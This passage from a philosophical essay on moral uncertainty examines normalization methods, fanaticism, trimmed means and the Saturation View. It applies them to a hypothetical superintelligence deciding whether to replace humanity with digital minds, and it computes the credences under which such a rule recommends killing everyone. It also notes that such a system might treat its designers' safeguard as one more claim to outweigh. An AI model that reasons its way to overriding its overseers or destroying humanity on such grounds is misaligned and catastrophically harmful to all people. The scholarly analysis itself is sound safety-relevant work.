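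Sepielli objects that the choice of range is arbitrary, since one could instead equalize the distance from the best option to the average one. MacAskill and colleagues agree, and they show that equalizing ranges can give some theories far too much influence. Suppose Sophie has 1 percent credence in an absolutist theory, on which every act is either permissible or forbidden, and 99 percent in a utilitarian theory whose best outcome is saving 10 billion lives and whose worst is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. If the ranges are equal across all possible decisions, telling a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as those 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie must therefore tell the truth to a murderer at the door, even if her family will be killed as a result.

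They recommend equalizing the variance instead, a method they developed with Owen Cotton-Barratt. The variance is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. An absolutist theory puts nearly all its options at one extreme or the other, so its variance is large relative to its range, and equalizing the variance reduces its influence.

One argument for equalizing variance across theories is that a theory has no influence if it scores all options the same, so its influence plausibly depends on how far its scores are from uniform. If we treat the scores as coordinates of a point in space, the distance to the nearest uniform theory is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. A second argument is based on how much a small increase in an agent's credence in a theory would improve her decisions by that theory's own standard. Equalizing this improvement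 across theories also equalizes their variances.

Now apply equal say to the superintelligence. Let $e$ be the fraction of total utilitarian value lost by reserving the humans' share, and let the protective theory be indifferent between Reserve and Halt. With the range of each theory set to 1, the scores are:

| | Total utilitarianism (credence $p$) | Protective theory (credence $q$) | Expected choiceworthiness |
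|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 1 | 0 | $p$ |
| Reserve | $1-e$ | 1 | $p(1-e)+q$ |
| Halt | 0 | 1 | $q$ |

Reserve always beats Halt, and it beats Replace whenever $q > pe$. Shulman and Bostrom's mixed policy uses a share of 0.0001. With that value for $e$, humans survive if the protective theory is more than one ten-thousandth as likely as total utilitarianism. Equalizing the variances gives almost exactly the same threshold if all three options have equal weight.

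But if Halt is not available, Reserve becomes the worst option under total utilitarianism, so its score falls from $1-e$ to 0. The expected scores are then $p$ for Replace and $q$ for Reserve, so the option preferred by the theory with more credence is chosen. Greaves and Ord note that normalizing over only the two options being compared removes all differences in stakes between theories.

| Credences: $p = 0.6$, $q = 0.4$, with $e = 0.0001$ | Replace | Reserve | Halt |
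|---|---|---|---|
| All three options available | 0.6 | 0.99994 | 0.4 |
| Only Replace and Reserve available | 0.6 | 0.4 | (none) |

Adding Halt, an option the superintelligence would never choose, is enough to save humanity. Without Halt, losing the humans' share is the worst outcome on the total utilitarian scale. Halt would waste nearly everything, so adding it makes that loss trivial by comparison.

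Losing an option could put humans in danger. A superintelligence that had irrevocably launched its expansion into space could no longer leave all resources unused. Unless some other way of wasting the universe still counted as an option, the humans it had been sparing would then be at risk, even though nothing about them or their claims had changed. Gaining an option could also endanger them. If the superintelligence could torture everyone forever, the protective theory's range would have to widen to include that outcome, and killing everyone painlessly would seem less serious by comparison.

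MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this defect in their method. It violates *Contraction Consistency*, the principle that removing options one would not have chosen should not change which option is best. They tentatively accept the violation and answer two standard arguments for the principle, though neither answer helps someone whose survival depends on which options are on the list. The first argument is that people who violate the principle might be led through a series of trades that leaves them worse off, but MacAskill and colleagues doubt that such people are exploitable. The second is that voters could misreport their preferences to manipulate the outcome, but moral theories can't do that.

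Normalizing over all conceivable options, not just the available ones, would avoid the reversal, but an agent would then need to know the spread of each theory's scores over everything anyone could ever do. The total view has no best or worst conceivable outcome, so its range is undefined, although it can have a finite variance if extreme outcomes get little enough weight. After normalization, one star's worth of minds will count for very little if most of the weight is on choices about galaxies, but for a huge amount if most of it is on everyday choices.

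The available options need weights too. MacAskill and colleagues describe two theories that each have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting the last option into two identical ones changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, even though the split makes no moral difference. They solve this by giving each option a size, which is divided among its parts if the option is split. Splitting then has no effect on the variances, but the sizes still have to be chosen. If Halt took up a millionth of the space of options and the rest was divided equally between Replace and Reserve, the threshold would rise from $q > pe$ to about $q > 500pe$. With $e$ at 0.0001, humans would survive only if the protective theory was at least 5 percent as likely as total utilitarianism.

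### When the stakes really differ

Baker objects more fundamentally that giving theories equal influence discards the information that made MEC attractive. An agent might be divided equally between Singer's view, on which we must give up a great deal to help people in extreme poverty, and "Dudeism", a religion modeled on the film *The Big Lebowski* whose main teaching is to take it easy. Surely she should put far more of her time and money into helping the poor than into bowling. But after normalization, Dudeism influences her choices just as much as Singer's view does.

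The earlier case of Susan the doctor illustrates the drawback of normalizing. In MacAskill's thesis, she has two chimpanzee patients besides the human, Greg, and two of her options are to split the drug or to give all of it to the chimpanzees. If chimpanzee welfare doesn't matter, splitting is worth 99 and the alternative 0. If it matters as much as human welfare, splitting is worth 199 and the alternative 200. Ordinary MEC tells Susan to split the drug unless she is at least 99 percent sure that chimpanzees count equally. If these are her only two options and she normalizes, she should give the chimpanzees all of it and leave Greg untreated once she is 51 percent sure, even though this gains only one point if they do count equally.

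MacAskill and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say we owe fairness to people, and an agent cannot wrong a theory by representing its stakes as low when they are low. They recommend equal say only for theories that have no common scale. There is then no fact about which theory has more at stake, so any other scaling would favor one of them without justification. They would not normalize Susan's two views, which agree about human welfare. Baker thinks the underlying difficulty remains, because we want a rule that responds to high stakes but is not dominated by an improbable theory with enormous stakes, and it is hard to see how MEC could do both.

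They also reject equal say as an account of how theories compare. Take one utilitarianism that counts only humans and another that counts all sentient creatures, with each animal's life worth half a human's. A world with 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second. If the two theories must have the same range, the second theory's values have to be divided by five, which makes each human life worth only a fifth as much as on the first. But a person who comes to care about animals has no reason to care less about humans.

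The example also applies to digital minds. On a structural account, a utilitarian who learned that $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ programs were conscious would have to conclude that each human mattered vastly less than she had thought. It would be more natural to conclude that humans matter as much as before and that far more is now at stake, which is also the conclusion that endangers humans.

If only incomparable theories get equal say, humans are, oddly, safer when the superintelligence finds their moral protection impossible to compare with happiness than when it understands that protection as another claim about people's welfare. Total utilitarianism can still swamp a person-affecting theory, because the two share a scale, but a Kantian theory that shares no scale with total utilitarianism would get equal say. With all three options available and $e$ at 0.0001, one percent credence in the Kantian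 theory would be enough to save humans, even if total utilitarianism had all the rest.

### A universal scale and amplified theories

MacAskill and colleagues think that real comparisons between moral theories rest on a universal scale. They draw an analogy with mass. On one view, mass is ultimately a matter of which objects are heavier than which others, so a universe in which everything had twice the mass would be no different from ours. On the other, each object has a mass of its own, and the two universes would differ. They take the second kind of view about choiceworthiness, that each option has some definite amount of it and different theories are rival claims about how much.

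Two theories could therefore agree on every ranking and every ratio of value differences while one puts twice as much at stake in every choice. The higher-stakes theory is an *amplified* copy of the other. "Total utilitarianism" then names a family of infinitely many theories, and an agent needs a credence in each.

MacAskill and colleagues give examples in which two theories that rank acts the same way seem to differ in how much they put at stake. In one, Ursula thinks harmful acts are ten times as wrong as harmful omissions, then decides that they are equally wrong. She might conclude that killing is less wrong than she thought, or that letting people die is much worse, in which case she might feel horror at having done something like murder all her life. The two conclusions call for different feelings, even though they lead to the same rankings.

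A change of mind like Ursula's could decide what happens to humans. Suppose a superintelligence starts with a theory on which killing is 1,000 times as bad as letting die, then comes to give that theory and total utilitarianism equal credence. Suppose also that keeping a human alive means forgoing 500 digital lives, as in the ten-kilowatt reserve. If the utilitarian theory lowers the weight of killing to that of letting die, each digital life counts for 1 and the human's death for 1,000 on the original theory, so Reserve wins by two to one. If it instead raises the weight of letting die to that of killing, each digital life counts for 1,000, and Replace wins by 500 to one.

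Replace can win even if the superintelligence thinks the amplified version is unlikely. If it gave that version a tenth of its utilitarian credence, each digital life would count for about 101 on average, and Replace would win if utilitarianism as a whole was more than about 2 percent as likely as the protective theory. So the exchange rate depends mostly on the most extreme versions that the superintelligence takes seriously.

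MacAskill and colleagues say that an agent should divide her credence among the copies using the ordinary methods of moral philosophy, such as intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. Her reasons for adopting a theory can also help. For example, someone who becomes an impartial utilitarian because she decides that all humans are her kin has reason to think that strangers matter more than she used to believe, but someone who is drawn to the theory's simplicity has little reason to think so.

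Extremely amplified copies of a theory are the "hysterical" theories to which Greaves and Ord would give very low credence, but Baker doubts that we can dismiss them so easily. An amplified theory has the same verdicts, explanations and simplicity as the original, so only raw intuition can tell them apart. Giving the extreme copies low credence may not be enough. If an agent's credence falls by a factor of ten each time the amplification rises by a factor of ten, every step adds the same amount to the expected stakes, and the sum grows without limit. MEC yields an answer only if her credence falls faster than that. Protective theories can also be amplified, so this problem does not always count against humans.

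### Comparing bounded and unbounded views

The choice of matching point matters especially when value has an upper limit on one theory and none on another. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) works through a case with three utilitarian views, each given a credence of one third. Value has no limit in either direction on the first view and is limited in both directions on the second. On the third, value has an upper limit, but suffering can make things worse without limit. "Common-sense utopia" is a free and happy society of a hundred billion people living mostly around one star.

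| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

If we average the table's rows, common-sense utopia is worth about 0.53, so a 54 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 46 percent chance of extinction would be slightly better. But the table's values depend on Forethought's decision to set the gap between extinction and the best feasible future to 1 on every view, which it calls "an entirely arbitrary choice".

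Setting the value of the best feasible future to 1 also means that discovering more galaxies would make an agent give an unbounded view almost no weight in ordinary decisions, which Forethought finds absurd. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On an unbounded view, the best feasible future was therefore more than a billion times better than it had seemed. If we still set its value to 1, everything of a familiar size must shrink to less than a billionth of its previous value on that view.

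Forethought prefers to compare the views in pairs rather than use a statistical rule. The unbounded view and the view with only an upper limit seem to agree about how bad suffering is, so the worst future should have the same value on both. The two bounded views seem to agree about good futures, so their upper limits should match. Applying both comparisons multiplies all the unbounded view's numbers in the table by 10,000.

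The choice of scaling can change which option ranks higher. Forethought compares a safe option, which has a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 percent chance each of the best future and extinction, with a risky one, which has a 70 percent chance of the best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. If dystopia is the worst feasible future, the first scaling gives the safe option a value of about 0.5 and the risky one about −333, which is far worse than extinction. The pairwise scaling gives them about 167 and 1,667. When Forethought equalizes the variances instead, the safe option scores only slightly higher than the risky one.

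The figure of 0.0001 for common-sense utopia understates the gap between it and the best feasible future. If value is proportional to the number of stars, a society around one star has about $10^{-22}$ of the value of the best feasible future on the unbounded view. Matching the views at common-sense utopia instead of at the best future would therefore multiply the weight of the unbounded view by nearly $10^{22}$. For a superintelligence that gave some credence to each kind of view, this choice of scale could matter more than all its evidence for either.

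Forethought cautiously concludes that, under both the pairwise method and variance normalization, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. Unbounded views should therefore have more influence on choices among options that are all better than extinction. Replace could well be one of those options, because Forethought counts the end of humanity as extinction only if no morally valuable successor takes its place.

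## Whether domination by an unlikely theory discredits the rule

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) can require a superintelligence to kill everyone because of a moral theory it considers almost certainly false. Many people would take this as evidence against MEC. The general problem is fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines this as the view that for any value $v$, however large, and any probability $\varepsilon$ above zero, however small, there is some finite value $V$ such that getting $V$ with probability $\varepsilon$, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting $v$ for certain.

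Wilkinson's main example involves digital minds. A donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets, which will certainly save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the research succeeds, it will lead to infinitely many blissful simulated lives. Even if the chance of success is only 1 in $10^{100}$, a donor who maximizes expected value should let the person die and fund the research. A large enough finite number of lives would have the same effect.

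In "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment from Bostrom, a mugger offers to create an astronomical amount of value in return for the victim's wallet. The victim can't be certain that he is lying, so if she maximizes expected value, it seems that she must pay. Baker describes a moral version in which a high-stakes theory takes the mugger's place:

| | Moderate theory (credence 0.99999) | High-stakes theory (credence 0.00001) | Expected choiceworthiness |
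|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 5 | about 10 |
| Option B | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 |

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) recommends B, although the agent is 99.999 percent sure that A is better. In Pascal's mugging, the victim can trust the mugger less as his promises grow. It is harder to justify lowering one's credence in a moral theory as its stakes grow, because an amplified copy of a theory, which ranks options the same way but with higher stakes, is as simple as the original.

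### The case for accepting fanaticism

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for $10^{50{,}000}$ years but has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working, and the person dies that night.

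Each swap seems reasonable, but accepting all of them seems mad. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value risky prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, every swap is worth making, which amounts to fanaticism. Under a timid theory, one of the swaps is not worth making, so at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. Under a non-transitive theory, each swap is an improvement, but the last ticket is not better than the first. If a superintelligence followed a reckless theory, enough digital minds could outweigh any doubt about total utilitarianism, whereas under a timid theory their number would stop mattering at some level of doubt.

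Wilkinson argues that timidity is worse than it looks. Suppose that a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize, however large, is never better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If such a chance could still be better than saving one life for certain, then multiplying the number of lives at stake in both options by 1,000 would change the ranking, even though each life counts the same on the total view. If it couldn't, then it couldn't be better than even a trivial sure gain. There would then have to be two probabilities between one in a trillion and certainty, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than a trivial gain at the higher one.

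Another argument concerns events the agent can't affect. Barrett (2024), in *In Defense of Moderation*, illustrates it with small numbers, using a 20 percent chance to stand in for a tiny one. The five columns are equally likely, and the background is the number of happy lives in some distant place or time.

| | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky option | 1,000 lives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
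| Safe option | 1 life | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risky plus background | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe plus background | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Someone who isn't a fanatic might prefer the safe option when considering it by itself. But with the background included, the safe option gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 lives, and the risky option gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000. The risky option is now clearly better by *stochastic dominance*, the principle that improving some of a gamble's prizes without changing the probabilities improves the gamble.

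In Wilkinson's first case, the background is the history of ancient Egypt. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must then let her uncertainty about the ancient Egyptians influence what she does today, although nothing she does can affect them. In a second case, the background is the Bronze Age Indus Valley civilization, and the agent could remove her uncertainty by spending years on archaeology. She knows that whatever she found, she would no longer think the risky option better, yet she must choose it until she has done the research. Wilkinson concludes that accepting fanaticism is less absurd than this.

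Wilkinson also doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are very reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another study, many people thought an operation with a one percent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. If people treat a one percent chance as zero, the same mistake may partly explain their horror at fanatical choices.

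### Replies from the moderates

Barrett responds that fanaticism seems worse the more one thinks about it, so the resistance to it can't be only a careless first reaction. Barrett answers the devil's offers by arguing that some probabilities are small enough to neglect, and that the boundary is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but this doesn't prove that a single grain is a heap. Likewise, no single swap seems to turn a real chance into a negligible one, even though the swaps start with a ticket that plainly offers a real chance and end with one that plainly doesn't.

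*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines the arguments from Egypt and the Indus Valley. As Barrett explains, its main result is that fanatics cannot make their decisions independent of the background either. The St. Petersburg gamble yields 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on forever, so its expected value is infinite. Suppose two such gambles, X and Y, depend on the same pointer and coin. X yields 2 lives if the pointer lands on the left and one of the larger prizes if it lands on the right, while Y does the reverse. They offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they are equally good.

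| | Probability 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X plus X | 4 lives | 8 | 16 | 32 | ... |
| Y plus X | 6 lives | 10 | 18 | 34 | ... |

Adding X to both makes Y the better choice. So anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and thinks value has no upper limit must sometimes let the background change her ranking, whether or not she is a fanatic. A fanatic could limit the requirement that the background make no difference to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Barrett replies that this would rarely help in practice, because we can't completely rule out that some distant civilization's welfare depended on a gamble like this one.

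Critics also object that ignoring small probabilities exposes an agent to "money pumps", series of trades that each look good to her but together leave her worse off for certain. Barrett concedes this but argues that fanatics face a worse pump. A fanatic who holds a St. Petersburg gamble will pay a little to swap it for one with slightly larger prizes. Once the new gamble has paid out some finite amount, she will give up any finite sum to get the old gamble back, because she values that gamble more than any prize it could yield. She ends up with the gamble she started with, minus both payments.

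Barrett discusses two main rules for ignoring small probabilities, without settling on one. Under *tail discounting*, the agent ignores the very best and very worst results of each option, up to some small total probability. Under *difference-making discounting*, which Barrett prefers, she does the same with the differences her choice would make. Suppose that a glorious future already has a one percent chance of happening without her, and that her donation would raise that chance by one in a billion billion. Tail discounting gives the increase full weight, because the chance of the glorious future is too large to ignore, while difference-making discounting ignores the increase.

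Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that real decisions are usually of this kind. For example, a voter's favorite candidate already has a fair chance of winning, and one more vote raises that chance very slightly. Someone who wants to avoid fanaticism in such cases must hold that some sure improvement is always worth more than a sufficiently small shift in probability from one outcome to another, however much the two outcomes differ in value. Tarsney shows that this leads to circular preferences. The table applies the proof to three equally likely states of the world, using a probability of one third in place of a tiny one. Its entries are numbers of happy lives.

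| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After the first trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After the second trade | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After the third trade | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each trade adds one life in two of the states and removes three in the third. If the agent treats the unlucky state as too improbable to outweigh a sure gain, she accepts all three trades and ends up with 3 lives for certain instead of 4. To avoid this cycle, she would have to deny that 4 lives for certain is better than 3, that an outcome can always be improved, or that her preferences should not be cyclic. With a realistic probability cutoff, the cycle could take $10^{15}$ trades, which makes it easier to accept.

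Tarsney doesn't conclude that we should be fanatics, because the argument for fanaticism also needs the premise that a rational agent can rank any two options, which Tarsney is inclined to reject. An agent could have no preference between a long shot and a sure thing, choose the sure thing, and keep her later choices consistent with that one. A superintelligence with incomplete preferences of this kind could either spare humans or replace them without being irrational.

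In the blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), Schwitzgebel responds to Beckstead and Thomas by denying that we have to pick from their list. He calls decision theory a tool that we can stop using when it gives bad results, as people did without it for most of history. That is sensible advice for a person, but a machine built to maximize expected choiceworthiness can't follow it unless its designers also gave it some other way to decide.

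### Whether the usual cures work for moral uncertainty

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that fanaticism also arises under factual uncertainty, and that the best solution to it in that case will probably be the best one for moral uncertainty too.

However, one of Wilkinson's defenses of fanatical choices fails for moral uncertainty. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that we live only once, so an individual has too little time for long shots to pay off. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless agents, and if all of them take long shots, some will succeed. Bets on a moral theory don't average out like this. If total utilitarianism is false, it is false in every decision, and no number of sacrifices will make one of them pay off. (Some bets on facts have the same feature. The positronium research, for instance, can succeed only if the universe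 has the right structure.)

Baker finds that the solutions decision theorists have proposed are hard to apply to moral uncertainty. A limit on how much value an outcome can have would let the agent refuse the mugger, but it fails if the agent gives any credence to a moral theory without such a limit, such as the total view.

If an agent ignores theories with small credences, its choice depends on how it counts theories. Suppose a superintelligence ignores every theory with a credence below 1 percent. It gives 10 percent to total utilitarianism and divides the rest equally among 100 theories that forbid killing everyone for different reasons. Each of these has a credence of 0.9 percent, so the superintelligence ignores them all and replaces humanity, though it was 90 percent sure that this was wrong. Barrett notes the same weakness in rules that ignore unlikely outcomes, since any outcome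 becomes unlikely if we describe it in enough detail. The superintelligence could instead group theories by what they imply about the choice, or use tail discounting, which depends on how much value is at stake rather than on the number of theories.

Another cure is to give less weight to unlikely gains without ignoring them. In Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility theory*, an agent passes probabilities through a risk function $r$ before using them. Baker's example is $r(p) = p^2$, which makes a coin toss for 10 or nothing worth 2.5 instead of 5. To apply this to humans, set the value of Reserve at zero on both theories. Replace is then a gamble with a gain of $G$ if total utilitarianism is true and a loss of $k$ if the protective theory is true, both per living human. It wins when

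$$r(p)\,(G + k) > k$$

With one percent credence in total utilitarianism, $r(p)$ is one in 10,000. The table shows how many lives' worth of well-being killing one person must count for if humans are to survive.

| What humans keep | Humans survive under MEC if $k$ exceeds | Humans survive under $r(p) = p^2$ if $k$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Sun | 24 trillion | 240 billion |
| 10 kilowatts each | 5 | 0.05 |

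This much risk aversion lowers both thresholds by a factor of about 100. In the second row, even a person-affecting theory that counts only the 40 years of life each victim would lose ($k$ = 0.4) is enough for the rule to favor saving humanity. In the first row, the threshold of 240 billion is still far higher than most people would give. Baker objects that high enough stakes will always overcome risk aversion unless the risk function reduces small probabilities to zero. A function that does this has the problems of ignoring small probabilities. For instance, it would treat a lottery that almost certainly pays a penny but carries a tiny chance of doom as a sure gain of a penny.

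According to *Knowledge-First Decision Theory*, an agent may ignore any possibility she knows to be false, even if her credence in it is slightly above zero. We plausibly know that the mugger has no magical powers, so we can refuse to pay him. But to protect MEC from domination by unlikely theories in the same way, we would have to know that every high-stakes moral theory is false. Baker thinks we don't know this about total utilitarianism, or about absolutist theories like Kant's, which always forbid certain acts.

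Baker also argues that we can't rule out a theory merely because its stakes are too high. If you glance at a crowded hall that contains exactly fifty people and judge that there are at least fifty, you are right, but you could easily have thought the same if there had been forty-nine. So you don't know that there are at least fifty. Similarly, someone who rejects a theory because its stakes are slightly too high would probably also have rejected a version with slightly lower stakes that was acceptable and might be true. A superintelligence may make finer distinctions than we can, but if it is still seriously considering total utilitarianism, it doesn't know that the theory is false.

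Even if one of these cures is right, an agent may be unsure that it is, and the problem can then recur when the agent weighs the rules against each other. In the table with options A and B, MEC favors B by about 5 points. Baker compares it with a cautious rule that caps how much any result can count, which favors A by about 5 points. If the stakes under the high-stakes theory rise from a million points to a billion, MEC favors B by nearly 10,000, while the cautious rule's margin for A barely changes. An agent who weighed the two rules by their expected value would therefore follow MEC. Beckstead and Thomas similarly find that if agents handle uncertainty about value with expected utility theory, any credence in a reckless theory makes them reckless.

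Baker suggests that a defender of MEC could avoid this problem by saying that everyone should follow the correct decision theory, whatever they believe about it. Designers could get the same effect by building a cautious rule into the machine and not letting it reconsider, but then they would have to be right about the rule themselves.

### Trimming the extremes

Computer scientists Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) propose a different rule for machines in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*. They imagine a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the room on the right. The room on the left has a 50 percent chance of containing four people, so going left saves two people on average. The robot has 99 percent credence in utilitarianism, which favors the left room, and one percent in a deontological theory that says it must save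 the person it knows to be in danger.

| | Utilitarianism (99%) | Deontology (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Under MEC, the robot goes right. Szabo and colleagues instead propose a *trimmed mean*, which statisticians use to keep extreme values from distorting an average. For each option, the robot ranks the theories by the score each gives it. It removes theories from the bottom of the list as long as their combined credence stays within a limit, such as 10 percent, and does the same at the top. It then weights the remaining scores by credence and adds them up. This removes deontology from both lists, so the left room scores −0.99 and the right room −1.98, and the robot goes left.

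Szabo and colleagues also formally define fanaticism as a property of decision rules. A rule is fanatical at level $c$ if, whatever theories and options an agent starts with, someone could add new theories with a total credence of at most $c$ that would dictate the ranking regardless of the other theories. MEC is fanatical at every level, however low, because the new theory only has to make the gaps between options large enough. A trimmed mean with a limit of 10 percent is fanatical at every level above 10 percent, but not at or below it. Trimming as much as possible leaves the median score, and choosing the option with the highest median is not fanatical at any level below 50 percent. The drawback is that an agent with 51 percent credence in one theory will ignore all the others, however much is at stake. They therefore suspect that moderate trimming is best.

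Trimming protects humans if total utilitarianism is the unlikely theory. With a 10 percent limit, a superintelligence that gave total utilitarianism one percent credence and a protective theory the rest would leave humans alone. At 11 percent credence, however, total utilitarianism would keep its full weight, and Replace would win as easily as it does under MEC.

In other cases, humans would survive under MEC but die under trimming. Suppose that total utilitarianism has 92 percent credence and the protective theory 8 percent, that humans need 10 kilowatts each, and that $k$ is one million. Under MEC, the weighted gain from Replace is 0.92 × 500, or 460 lives per person, and the weighted loss is 0.08 × 1,000,000, or 80,000. Humans survive because an unlikely theory with high stakes dominates the calculation. Trimming removes that theory's score for Replace, so humanity dies. The robot example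 has the same structure, since the theory excluded there is the one with strict duties to individuals.

### Insurance or mugging?

Greaves and Ord don't think it is always objectionable for a theory with low credence to decide what we do. They distinguish cases that resemble buying insurance from cases that resemble Pascal's mugging. People sensibly insure their homes against fire even though the chance of one is small. The chance that the mugger is telling the truth is so much smaller that letting it decide what we do seems absurd.

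By this test, replacing humans can look more like insurance. Greaves and Ord put the minimum credence in the total view and its critical-level relatives at about one percent. That is far above the cutoffs for ignoring small probabilities that Barrett reports, which are one in 10,000 (proposed by Buffon in 1777), one in 144,768 (Condorcet in 1785) and about one in two quadrillion (Monton).

But that one percent is credence in an axiology alone, and Replace also requires that nothing forbids the killing. The illustrative figures below are therefore the credence in the axiology multiplied by the credence that nothing forbids the killing.

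| Credence in the total view | Credence, given that view, that killing everyone for a better outcome is permissible | Combined credence | Cutoffs that exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 100 | none |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | none |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Buffon's |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | Buffon's and Condorcet's |

In the last row, if humans keep the whole Sun and $k$ is one million, MEC would still choose Replace, since a credence of one in 2.4 billion is enough. Buffon's or Condorcet's cutoff would save everyone. So a cutoff can protect humans, but only if the superintelligence is almost certain that killing them is forbidden. At the credences moral philosophers usually give to views their colleagues defend, a cutoff would not change the choice.

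The comparison with insurance also fails because Replace involves a far greater sacrifice. A homeowner pays an affordable premium, and even the mugger only wants a wallet. In Greaves and Ord's extinction example, the present generation gives up 0.1 percent of its well-being. Replace kills everyone who exists, most of whom have not agreed to the policy. Greaves and Ord's defense that their recommendations are not repugnant therefore doesn't extend to Replace.

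A defender of MEC could reply that the calculation already includes our horror at the killing, because that horror is why we give protective theories so much credence. Using it as evidence against MEC would then count it twice. This reply works against someone who objects only that killing everyone is wrong, but not against someone who judges that an agent who is 99 percent sure that an act is mass murder ought not to do it. That judgment is about how to act under uncertainty, which is what MEC is supposed to be a rule for, and no credence in a moral theory already includes it.

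Still, few of us object when a small probability prevents an act. If there is a one percent chance that pressing a button will kill everyone, nobody should press it for a modest benefit. An unlikely possibility decides that case too, so the objection to Replace must be about more than low credence. The difference seems to be that the unlikely possibility is a reason to leave people alone in the button case, but a reason to kill them in Replace. MEC reflects this difference only through the weight that each theory gives to killing. Designers could require the superintelligence to be nearly certain that an act is permissible before it does irreversible harm to others. But if the superintelligence treated that requirement as one more moral claim that might be false, it would weigh the requirement against $10^{25}$ happy lives.

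## What happens if value has an upper limit

The thresholds so far are based on the assumption that value keeps rising as digital minds multiply. If it levels off instead, the last star may add almost nothing, and a superintelligence could leave it to humans while losing little value. The limit could be part of a moral theory, which would set a maximum on how good any outcome can be. It could also be part of the decision rule, which would cap how much any theory's stakes can count.

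### The Saturation View

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that MacAskill published in April from joint work with Christian Tarsney, proposes a theory with a built-in limit on value. It starts from the objection that the total view recommends copying the most efficient happy mind as often as possible. MacAskill compares a world of varied, excellent lives with an equally large world in which everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the varied one. He thinks the varied world is better, although nearly every standard axiology ranks the world of copies higher because it has more total well-being, a higher average and perfect equality.

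On the Saturation View, experiences come in types, which differ in qualities such as warmth, awe and complexity. The types form a landscape in which similar ones lie close together. Each good experience lights up its own point and a small area around it, in proportion to how good it is. A *saturation function* turns the amount of welfare near a point into brightness, which rises ever more slowly toward a ceiling. The value of a world is its total brightness from good experiences minus its total brightness from bad ones:

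$$V = \int C(s)\,\varphi(I^+(s))\,ds \;-\; \int C(s)\,\varphi(I^-(s))\,ds$$

Here $I^+(s)$ and $I^-(s)$ are the amounts of good and bad welfare near type $s$. The saturation function $\varphi$ never exceeds 1, and $C(s)$ is the most that $s$ can contribute to $V$. The contributions have a finite sum, so $V$ has a limit.

The draft includes a toy version with nine types in a three-by-three grid and $\varphi(x) = x/(x+1)$. A strongly good experience divides its welfare equally between its own cell and the cells that touch it, including diagonally. If its type is in the middle of one side, the welfare is split among six cells, so six units give each cell an intensity of 1 and a brightness of 1/2, for a total brightness of 3. The table applies the same rule to larger amounts of welfare.

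| Total welfare | Types of experience | Value of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | One type | 3 |
| 12 | One type | 4 |
| 60 | One type | 5.45 |
| 600 | One type | 5.94 |
| 600 | Two types on opposite sides, 300 each | 8.85 |

Copies of a single type can never bring the value to 6, but the value of a varied world can get arbitrarily close to 9.

The limit also blocks fanaticism. Suppose an empty world is worth 0 and no world is worth more than $V_{max}$. Then a gamble that succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves an empty world is worse than a guaranteed outcome $B$ whenever $p$ is below $V(B)/V_{max}$. In the toy version, a guaranteed value of 3 beats any gamble with less than a one-third chance of success, however large the prize. MacAskill argues that this gives a principled point at which to stop accepting trades like the devil's, which multiply the welfare by ten and slightly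 lower its probability. The trades stop being worthwhile once ten times the welfare could only add more of the experiences that are already abundant.

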